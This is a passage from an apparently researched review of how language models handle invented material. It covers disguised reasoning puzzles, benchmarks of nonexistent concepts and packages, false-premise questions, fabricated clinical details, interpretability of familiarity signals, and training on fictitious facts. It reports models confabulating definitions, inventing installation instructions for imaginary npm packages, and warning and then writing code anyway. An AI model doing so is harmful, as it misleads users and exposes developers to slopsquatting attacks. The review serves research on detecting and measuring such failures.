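Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. I don't think the comparison is enough to show that. In both columns the model has already answered "yes", so a model that always says "yes" would score 100% in one and 0% in the other without resisting any evidence. A test in which the model has answered "no" and the evidence then supports "yes" would distinguish confirmation bias from a tendency to say "yes".

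Several models also labelled new evidence as weakening the conclusion but kept it anyway. GPT-5-mini gave the right label in 95% of such cases but the right answer in only 20%. To test whether models had knowledge they failed to use, the researchers asked six other models for the label before the answer. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on the label fell from 97% to 26%, so much of its apparent understanding had depended on answering the main question first.

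The invented words may add little to the difficulty of default rules. In a side experiment, Sadhu and colleagues kept the rules but replaced the invented names with real ones, such as "mandolin". For four Gemma models and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, accuracy on default rules changed by less than 3 points. On branching inheritance problems, all five did better with real names, by 2 to 24 points.

### Success that takes many more steps

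QwQ-32B wrote 3,633 tokens on average for an ordinary Blocksworld problem and 16,186 for the same problem with the "attack" and "feast" names. It probably uses many of the extra tokens to work out what the actions do, because it can't rely on the usual meaning of "succumb" as it can with "put down" and has to infer the action's effect from the stated conditions. With random-string names, the chain of thought became short again once the model had recognised the problem and could translate the names, which supports this explanation.

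Needing more steps doesn't suggest that the model is reciting a memorised plan, since such a plan would be quick to produce and would contain the wrong words. But a long chain of thought doesn't show how efficiently the model searched. Four blocks allow only 125 situations, including those in which the hand holds a block, so a model with 16,000 tokens could get a long way by trial and error. Trial and error would not work on the larger tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 31 solutions to 45 obfuscated Blocksworld tasks are better evidence of a general method.

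More reasoning does not always help. Thinking mode almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's difficulty with contrary evidence, but GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, still gave the wrong answer in four out of five cases.

The extra steps also affect how to interpret a familiarity gap. QwQ-32B had to stop at 24,576 tokens, not far above its average for disguised problems, so some of its failures may be unfinished attempts, as with the long multiplications in base 7. A higher limit could shrink the gap without any change in the model. Two versions of a test can also produce the same score while one takes several times as many tokens. For someone who needs an answer quickly or cheaply, that difference matters as much as a difference in accuracy, but readers can see it only if the tester reports token counts with the scores.

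## Do models notice that something does not exist?

In most of the tests so far, a model can work out the right answer from the prompt, but a question about something that does not exist has no answer to work out. For example, "entermolecule chemistry" is not a real field, so a model asked what it means should abstain. Any definition it gives is a confabulation, however sensible it sounds.

A question about something that does not exist has no answer, and a model succeeds by noticing this. Any specific answer is wrong, so marking is simpler and the tester needs no answer key. Base-9 addition problems do have answers, but the model can't rely on remembered ones, so success suggests that it can apply the rule. Questions about invented documents, like the one about Velanthor, also have answers, because the prompt supplies the facts.

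### Building things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) assembles 62,411 non-existent concepts from pieces of real ones. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are named entities such as festivals, elections and battles.

To make a term, a program joins the beginning of one real word to the end of another, cutting where it finds a common prefix or suffix. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". The program then replaces half the words of a real term with other words, real or blended, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". For entities, it finds word sequences that recur in real names, such as "Methods in" for conferences and "Battle for" for historical events, and adds rarer words to make names like "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner". Jung and Gonen discarded every candidate that appeared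 in a very large collection of text.

The four main prompt types are questions about whether the concept exists, what it means, and which date and place are associated with it. All but the first presuppose that the concept exists. A language model judged whether each response abstained, which included admitting ignorance, questioning the term or asking for context. On a sample of 120 responses, the judging model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

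Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six of them on the whole benchmark and the rest on subsets. These are the percentages of wrong answers for seven of the models on a subset of 1,060 invented terms:

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
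| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 model from Google, wrongly accepted 6.3% of the invented terms when asked whether they exist, but explained 41.6% of the same terms when asked what they mean. It must therefore have explained at least 35% of the terms despite doubting or rejecting them when asked whether they exist.

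Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when a question presumes that the concept exists. That can't be the whole explanation, because questions about a term's date or place also presume that it exists, and most models gave fewer wrong answers to those than to questions about its meaning. Jung and Gonen add that a question about meaning allows a wider range of plausible answers.

Some of the invented terms have a sensible reading. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model that explains "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has interpreted the phrase much as a doctor might. "Urodynamic carotid stenosis" has no such reading, because it combines the bladder with an artery in the neck. The rates for meaning probably include some reasonable interpretations that lacked a caveat. The rates for dates and places are better evidence of confabulation,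 since a model can't work out from an invented term's words when or where it originated.

### Larger, slower and more specialised models

Larger models did not reliably do better. Among the five Qwen 3 models, wrong answers about the places of invented entities fell from 33% at 1.7 billion weights to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B, but the two come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

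The open reasoning models did well on questions about existence and badly on nearly everything else. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepted only 4% of the terms as real but explained 55% of them. It explained 41% at medium effort, but this is weak evidence that longer reasoning helps, because the figures count only completed answers. At medium effort, the model finished 80% of its answers about meaning and 25% of those about place, and ran out of tokens on the rest.

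Training on a specialist field had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, gave wrong answers about invented medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model. Two other specialist models did worse than their general counterparts: BioMistral 7B, at 76% compared with 67%, and the legal model SaulLM 7B, at 90% compared with 64%.

A response that counts as an abstention can still contain false claims. When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted that the event had happened, but then falsely said that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had grounded a Delta plane. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found false or invented claims in 11 of them, so the rates in the table understate how often models make things up.

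### Why real concepts belong in the test

A model could get a perfect score on invented concepts by abstaining on every question. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the same questions about common real concepts that each appear at least 500 times in their text collection. Most models abstained much more on invented concepts than on common ones. But three of the models that did best on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones. Their low rates of confabulation may come partly from a general tendency to abstain.

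A model is sometimes right to abstain on a real concept, because many scientific terms have no place of discovery. Jung and Gonen found that models often abstained on common concepts by accepting that the concept exists but declining to give a date or place for it.

They also tested rare real concepts, which appeared at most 15 times in the collection. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt type and kind of concept, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those on rare concepts, but at only 0.306 with those on common ones. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. For a typical model, only 9% of the abstentions would have to change type for the mix of types of abstention to match between invented and rare concepts, compared with 43% between invented and common ones.

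Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones, which are hard to test because few people can check the answers. The 64 combinations involve only eight models, so they are weaker evidence than 64 independent results would be. But if a model treats an obscure disease and an imaginary one alike, it is probably responding to unfamiliarity and cannot separately tell whether the disease exists. It would then doubt some real things and accept some imaginary ones that sound familiar.

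### Impossible programs and missing packages

Programming requests can separate these two abilities because they can be impossible for different reasons. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 impossible requests and gave them to 17 open models. Some require something theoretically impossible, such as keeping an exact count of the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others require a package that does not exist. Packages are ready-made code that programmers download from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript. A third group includes misspelled names of real packages and familiar problems with an altered condition.

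In 54% of cases, the models wrote code with no basis in any real package or possible algorithm. They refused in 31%, and in the remaining 15% they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, several configuration options and a security tip when asked about the imaginary npm package "dotenv-vault-lite". Sixteen of the 17 models failed on that request.

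Such answers create a security risk known as slopsquatting. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and publish malicious code under it. A developer who follows the model's instructions will then install that code.

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks but only somewhat better at recognising missing packages and features. The table gives the percentage of responses that Dasu and colleagues counted as hallucinations, their term for code without a real basis:

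| Weights | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Non-existent packages and features | Non-existent npm and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32 | 61 | 85 |

The smaller models ran in compressed form and the five largest at full precision, so size may not account for the whole improvement. But the two middle columns come from the same models, and compression alone wouldn't obviously explain why the values fall so much further in one than in the other.

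A likelier reason is that the two tasks require different knowledge. Computer scientists have proved that exact counting of this kind needs more memory as the number of items grows, and a model can recall that result or work it out. But it can't deduce that nobody has published "dotenv-vault-lite", because the name follows the same pattern as many real packages and someone could have published it after the model's training ended. Without looking it up, a model can at most recognise that it has no information about the package and say so.

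The models were good at spotting names that looked wrong. They failed on only 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, but on 94% of those with a well-formed imaginary npm package. They also failed more often when a request described the code as an example for internal documentation (64%) than when the user claimed to be learning the language (43%). Each request appeared in only one wording, so part of this difference may come from the requests themselves rather than their wording, although the ordering held after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request.

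In about a fifth of the failures, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues count this as a failure, whereas Jung and Gonen would usually count a clear enough warning as an abstention. Not counting these cases as failures would lower the overall failure rate from 54% to about 44%. The stricter scoring makes sense for this use because a developer who copies the code and skips the text is at risk with or without the warning.

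Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 nearly identical requests that could be satisfied, and the models wrongly refused only 1 time in 1,547, so caution does not explain why they refused impossible requests. These controls replace the imaginary package with a real one that does the same job. They don't test obscure real packages, where wrongful refusals seem most likely.

### False assumptions about real things

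A fabricated premise can also involve familiar things. The person and the drug in "When did Marie Curie discover penicillin?" are both real, so the model can't rely on an unfamiliar name to detect the error. It has to recognize that Curie did not discover penicillin.

Early datasets such as FalseQA and (QA)² contain questions with false premises. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined these with other sources to make a set of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Besides false premises, the set covers unknown answers, missing information, outdated facts and matters of opinion. They tested 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and measured how often each one abstained when it should. Model size made almost no difference. On average, the Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights abstained about equally often.

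Researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from, which is much fairer than comparing unrelated models. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, and the drop appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. In one test, the researchers deleted everything but the final question from school mathematics problems. The reasoning models often made up the missing numbers and solved the problems.

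The models' chains of thought frequently contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Giving one model, s1.1, more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers doesn't reward a model for saying that a problem has no answer. In a separate series of models, saved after each stage of training, abstention fell after the reinforcement-learning stage, which fits this explanation.

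The result comes from only two pairs of models, all small by current standards, and the scoring model's labels matched human labels only 88% of the time. Tests with OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort gave mixed results. Reasoning training can evidently reduce abstention, but these experiments don't show that it always does, and including unanswerable problems in the training might increase abstention instead.

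### One invented detail in a medical case

In medicine, a false detail can go unnoticed among many true ones. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 300 short patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians checked the cases. A response counted as a failure if it elaborated on the invented detail.

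On average, the six models failed 66% of the time under default settings and 44% of the time with a prompt designed to reduce such errors. The failure rate of GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which makes the choice of words less random, had no significant effect. That makes sense if the model's most probable response is itself a confabulation.

The warning clearly helped, but the improvement doesn't show the models could tell which detail was false. A prompt that makes a model more cautious may also lead it to question real tests and conditions. To measure this, a tester would need matched cases in which every detail is real, just as Jung and Gonen needed common concepts.

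*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such studies, classifies the work of Omar and colleagues as not mimicking real-world use because the misinformation is intentional. Doctors rarely invent a disease and ask about it, but patient records do contain errors, and a model has to deal with them, intentional or not. A larger study from February 2026 used more natural material. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, it tested nine models with more than a million prompts and found that models can repeat false medical claims that appear in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions of health.

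A failure rate also gives every confabulation the same weight. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do very different things. They tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which name something that does not exist, and graded unsupported answers by how much harm they could do. Two models with the same failure rate could therefore pose quite different risks.

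### Newer models and web search

GPT-4o is an old model, so its results are weak evidence about current ones. The newest result on invented terms is Gemini 3.6 Flash's 41.6%, no better than the 40.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. Gemini 3.6 Flash also did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on most of the questions about terms and entities. Progress on other tests has evidently not carried over to this one, at least in Google's faster models. Among open models, MiniMax-M3 is more encouraging. It failed on 31% of the requests for non-existent packages and features, about half the average for models of its size. But it also used its whole token limit without answering on 28 of the 361 programming requests, including 8 that could be satisfied.

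Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. Dasu and colleagues tested only open models, and the only closed models Jung and Gonen tested were Google's.

Both also tested models without web search, which many chatbots now use before they answer. Jung and Gonen report informally that search often helps chatbots abstain, probably because it finds no matches. In a side check that roughly measures this effect, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Google Search on, whether 2,260 of their concepts exist. It said yes for about 5% of those it answered. Without search, it had wrongly accepted about 7% of the same set. Some of the 5% may exist, so the true improvement could be larger.

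However, this check used the easiest of the four questions. It doesn't show whether search would stop models from explaining an imaginary term when asked what it means, which is a much more common mistake. Search is also less useful for rare subjects and in languages with fewer web pages, because it finds less. Some hospitals and government agencies can't use it at all, for privacy or security reasons. For programming, checking a package name against the registry would be more reliable than a general search, because the registry lists every package that developers can install from it.

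### Signals of familiarity inside a model

Research on models' internal workings helps explain why they treat unfamiliar things as they do. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for internal signs that a model recognises a name. It mainly tested two small Gemma 2 models, with questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong.

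They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal representation of a token into a small number of components. Each component has its own direction in the space of representations, and many correspond to something a person can recognise. For every component, they calculated

s = f_unknown − f_known

where f_unknown is the share of unknown entities on which the component is active, and f_known is the share of known ones. A component that is active on all unknown entities and no known ones would score 1. Reversing the subtraction finds components that signal a known entity.

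Some components in the middle layers scored well on all four kinds of entity, so they seem to respond to familiarity in general. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same two components also distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the made-up "Turquoise Submarine".

To find out whether these signals affect behaviour, the researchers changed them. If h is the model's representation of a token and d is the direction of a component, they replaced h with

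h′ = h + α·d

where α sets the strength of the change. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about each kind of entity. It even refused to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction lowered refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about a player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously said it didn't know.

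These interventions were strong, about twice the size of the representation, so they don't show how much the signals matter at their normal strength. Removing the "unknown" direction is a better test. Doing so sharply reduced refusals, which suggests that the model normally relies on this direction when it declines to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

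Ferrando and colleagues also identified part of the mechanism. To recall a fact about an entity, later parts of the model have to draw information from the tokens of its name. The "unknown" signal reduces how much they draw on those tokens, and the "known" signal increases it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but recognising an entity switches this default off. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name and answers. It doesn't recognise "Michael Batkin", so the default stays on and it replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

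The arrangement can fail without any interference. If a model recognises a name but knows little else about the person, recognition may still switch off the refusal, and the model then gives a plausible guess. For example, a model can recognise a scientist's name without being able to list that scientist's papers.

This may explain some of the failures on invented material, although neither team tested composite names like those Jung and Gonen use. "Delta Air train crash" is imaginary but contains the name of a real airline, and "dotenv-vault-lite" begins with the name of a real package. If familiar pieces are enough to weaken the refusal, models should confabulate more about invented concepts that resemble real ones. Jung and Gonen found this in all seven models they examined, but the correlation was weak (0.21), so resemblance explains only a little of why models confabulate more about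 some invented concepts than others.

### Reasoning, self-knowledge or habit

A failure to reason explains only some of these results. It plausibly explains the failures on impossible programming tasks, where a model has to connect a request with a theorem or spot a contradiction, and where larger models did much better. But a model cannot deduce from the prompt that a package does not exist, and reasoning models have no consistent advantage on requests involving imaginary packages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B failed on 68% of the requests that Dasu and colleagues wrote, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size, failed on 37%.

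Models also fail to notice that something does not exist partly because they are poor judges of what they know. They treat rare and imaginary things alike, and familiar-looking names mislead them. Gemma 2 2B's internal signals distinguished known entities from unknown ones, but this had little effect on what the model said about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew an entity that it knew nothing about, it still leaned towards "yes".

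That last result also points towards habit, since the model answers despite having a signal of its own ignorance, so a missing signal can't be the reason. *Refusing the Impossible* found that models gave warnings and then wrote code, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed doubts and then gave definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally understand whether a mathematics problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

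Changing the wording of a question can change the answer while the model's knowledge stays the same, which is the clearest evidence for habit. Gemini 3.6 Flash expresses doubt about most invented terms when the question invites it and explains many of them when it doesn't. Accepting what a user takes for granted is usually right, because most people who ask what a term means have seen it somewhere. Training that rewards helpful and definite answers would strengthen the habit.

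But habit can't be the only explanation, because the models that Omar and colleagues tested still elaborated on 44% of the invented details when the prompt included a warning. A model that answers "no" when asked whether a term exists may only be reacting to a suspicious question. If it would also answer "no" for an obscure real term, its answer shows caution rather than knowledge. Testing the existence question on rare real concepts, and reporting those results separately from the other prompt types, would show how much of the 6.3% error rate reflects an ability to tell real concepts from invented ones.

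Dasu and colleagues suggest that programming tools prompt a model to judge whether a request is feasible before prompting it to write the code. This would directly address the habit of accepting a request's assumption that a package exists, because the first prompt would not make that assumption. It would help less when the model wrongly classifies an invented name as real, so the tool would still have to check the package registry in those cases.

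## What can be learned by training a model on invented facts?

Researchers can deliberately put invented facts in a model's training data so that they know how the model learned them. With real facts, this is hard to tell. A model that knows where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned it from a biography, or it may have memorised the same question and answer from a quiz. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that filtering such questions out of the training data would not rule out memorisation, because versions in French or broken English could remain. With an invented person, researchers know every sentence the model has seen about her and control how often it sees each fact. A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), counts these exposures, for example 1,000 per fact.

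Researchers usually write each invented fact in several wordings and keep some wordings out of training. They then either train a small model from scratch or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further after its main training on general text (pretraining). Suppose one training sentence is "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The researchers can then test three things:

- Recall of the wording. They give the model the start of the sentence and see whether it continues word for word.
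- Recall of the fact in new words. They ask for Anya's date of birth.
- Conclusions that no document states. They ask whether she was born in an even-numbered month, or who was born on that date.

The scores need a baseline, because a model can guess well just by knowing which answers are common. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, compare their models with an ideal guesser that knows how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. If answer a occurs with frequency p(a), the guesser's average loss, which measures how surprising it finds the correct answers, is

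H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

A model with a lower loss than the guesser's on new wordings must have learned something about particular people. Zucchet and colleagues' models reached the guesser's loss quickly, then stayed there for a long time before learning any individual facts. The delay grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

### Biographies of people who never lived

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the other half.

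With one biography per person and the sentences always in the same order, the models learned the text but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal representations. They found that after varied training, the representation of a person's name contained nearly all the facts about that person, whereas after training on one biography per person, the facts were spread over the other words of the text. If the sentence about Anya's university always follows the same sentence about her birthplace, a model can use the whole preceding passage as its cue, which is missing from a question that contains only her name.

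Giving some people varied biographies also improved the models' answers about people with only one biography. Mixing questions about half the people into the training from the start helped too, raising accuracy on the other half to 86.6% even with a single biography each. The models in the 9.7% case had therefore stored the facts in a form that later fine-tuning could not make usable, rather than reaching a general limit of their design.

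### Realistic events that never happened

The biographies come from sentence templates and do not much resemble ordinary web pages. For *FictionalQA* (2025), Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write 15 documents about each, in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote 7,500 questions. The researchers kept only the 3,036 that were not duplicates and that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents.

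The researchers fine-tuned several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. To test verbatim memorisation, they gave a model the beginning of a document and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. With enough repetition, models reproduced the endings of documents they had trained on, but almost never those of documents left out of training. For the tests of factual memory, training was much shorter and stopped before the strongest models had memorised every ending.

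The models quickly memorised, word for word, plain fact sheets listing the people, places and dates of each event, but training on these sheets helped them least with the factual questions. Articles and posts in varied styles helped more. Because there were few fact sheets, the models also saw each one more often, so the experiment can't separate the effects of repetition and uniform format.

In one run, the researchers left a third of the events out of training entirely. These are Llama-3.1-8B's scores on multiple-choice questions with four options:

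| Questions about | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9 | 45.3 |
| Events left out of training | 30.5 | 43.4 |

The model improved by 13.4 points on events it had read about and by 12.9 points on events it had not. Testing only the events it had read about would have made the whole improvement look like the result of learning facts.

Part of the explanation is that some options were easy to rule out. The phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in almost a third of the questions, often where it made no sense, and the model learned to stop choosing it. But the two groups of questions still improved by similar amounts when Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded those cases. The model may also have learned what answers in GPT-4o's fiction tend to look like. For example, one question about an entrepreneur offers Lila Sorvino,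 Dr. Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott as three of its four options. The model probably did learn some facts, since accuracy rose more when the training documents covered all the events. But inventing material is evidently not enough to make the items independent of one another, especially when one model writes all of them.

A smaller experiment applies the idea of varied training to arithmetic. *Finding Memo*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths questions from the ALSA-5K set. The training questions used either all different names or repeated ones, as did the test questions, giving four combinations. Training and testing on different names produced the largest gain, 4.8%, while training on repeated names did little to improve results on questions with new names. This suggests that a model trained on repeated names ties part of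 the skill to those names. However, according to the summary of the results, gains were greatest where memorisation could help, which contradicts the 4.8% figure. The experiment is weak evidence for either finding because it used one small model and the gains were small.

### The reversal curse

The best-known result from this kind of training concerns the order in which a model learns a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented celebrities, with sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order, and then asked about the facts in both orders. These are the percentages of exact answers from the largest GPT-3 model:

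| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

A model trained on the sentence about Barrington could not produce her name when asked who directed the film. It gave her name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Training on facts about other celebrities stated in both orders didn't help. Yet models easily reversed a fact that was in the prompt, so they could make the inference but did not make it from facts learned in training.

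*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence is not always valid. "A dog is an animal" does not imply that an animal is a dog. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions that each fit only one person.

Later work has narrowed the finding without overturning it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Accuracy on reversed questions was near zero after fine-tuning and nearly perfect when the prompt contained all the training sentences. The fine-tuned model had learned which names come at the end of sentences, and it always chose one of those, whatever the question. The correct name was never among them, which helps explain why the scores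 were so low.

Fine-tuning did better when the facts formed a connected system. Lampinen and colleagues copied a real hierarchy of animals and objects and replaced its words with nonce words, so that "gruds" (dogs) are a type of "abmes" (mammals). The model reversed some of these facts at above-chance rates, perhaps because it could also work out the answer from related facts. The researchers also gave a model the training documents in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training data. This nearly closed the gap on the celebrities.

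Other remedies change the training method. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the next token, so from "Daphne Barrington is the director of ..." it learns to predict the film's title from her name and never the reverse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested methods that hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, this raised accuracy from near zero to 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B and 86.4% for BERT. When the researchers never hid the first item in the sentence, accuracy fell back to 0%.

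Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier given the difference between two representations could not tell whether they belonged to a fact and its reverse or to two different facts. The successful models seem to have stored two separate entries, one for each direction. The test could have missed a more complicated link between the two, but these models show no clear sign of having learned that both sentences express one fact.

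### Knowing who did what

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, tested facts with more participants. One of their 500 invented facts is that film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to producer Helen and actor Blake. They fine-tuned ten open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on ten wordings of each fact. The models then completed 76% to 87% of the training sentences exactly, but only 10% to 24% of new sentences in which the missing words were a participant. For example, one new sentence describes the presentation to Helen and Blake and ends where the director's name should go. Training on 30% of these new sentences raised the scores on the rest to between 16% and 31%, so the unfamiliar format explains only a small part of the gap.

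The experiment by Ma and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that current models lack the ability to connect roles with the people who fill them. They split each training sentence after its first verb, gave the model the first part, such as "Film director Paxton presented", and had it supply the rest. With this wording, the model practises continuing from Paxton's name but not producing it, which is what the test requires. Ma and colleagues reply that their wordings follow no fixed order, so reversal cannot be the whole explanation. It could still account for many of the failures. Scoring the questions separately by whether the model ever had to produce the name in training would show how many.

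Their evidence from inside the models is also limited. They trained a linear classifier to judge whether a role and a name belong together, using the representations r and n:

score = u·r + v·n + b

The score is the sum of one part for the role and one for the name, so the correct pairs, "director–Paxton" and "producer–Helen", always have the same total as the wrong pairs, "director–Helen" and "producer–Paxton". This kind of classifier therefore can't rate both correct pairs above both wrong ones, however well the model processes the sentence. Ma and colleagues also reached the same conclusion with non-linear classifiers, which don't have this limitation, so those results are stronger evidence.

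### Joining facts from separate documents

Some conclusions need facts from two documents. If one document names Anya's employer and another gives that employer's home city, a model could work out which city Anya's employer is based in, although no single document states it. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then tested them on questions that required combining two facts without writing out intermediate steps. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. Models can also fail at a single step of reasoning. In their companion paper, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models until they could recall everyone's birth month perfectly, but the models could not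 classify a month as even- or odd-numbered unless they first wrote it down.

Newer models are better at this with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without a chain of thought, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. *ImplicitHop* (2026) found similar two-hop scores, 37% to 64%, for three open models that had learned every fact involved. The same models scored at least 94% on chains of up to three facts when the prompt supplied the facts under invented names. Models therefore still combine facts from the prompt much more reliably than facts from memory.

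These results don't show that a current model could combine two facts it had learned only through fine-tuning. A real fact appears in many wordings and beside many related facts, and this kind of variety made the biographies usable. The 2024 success with one real and one invented fact also suggests that how a model learned a fact affects whether it can reason with it.

### Fictitious authors as a test of unlearning

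Machine unlearning methods aim to remove specific information from a trained model, such as private details or hazardous knowledge. Real facts are a poor test of these methods. If a model still correctly answers a question about a real author after unlearning, the method may have failed, or the model may have inferred the answer from other information it learned.

Invented authors remove much of this uncertainty. Researchers train a model on facts about fictitious authors, use an unlearning method to make it forget some of them, and check whether it has forgotten those authors and still knows the others. They can also train a copy that never saw the deleted authors, to see how a model would behave if the removal were perfect. Maini and colleagues created TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about fictitious authors, for this purpose in 2024.

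The experiments on learning show that a test of unlearning should ask questions in new words, because a model may stop reproducing a sentence but still know the fact. The test should also ask about each fact in both directions, since unlearning could remove one and leave the other if the model stores them separately. Llama-3.1-8B improved almost as much on events it had never read about as on those it had, so a model could still score above baseline after losing every fact. The test should therefore compare the model's score with that of the copy that never saw the deleted material.

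A method that passes the test may still fail to remove real information. Fine-tuning adds a fictitious author late and from a small set of documents, whereas a real fact may appear thousands of times in pretraining and become connected with much else the model learns. Real facts are therefore probably harder to remove.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments either fine-tune a model or train a very small one. Zucchet and colleagues' standard model has 44 million weights, not counting its embeddings. Large-scale pretraining costs far more. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimates that a single run costs roughly $100,000 for a model with 8 billion weights, which is still small by current standards.

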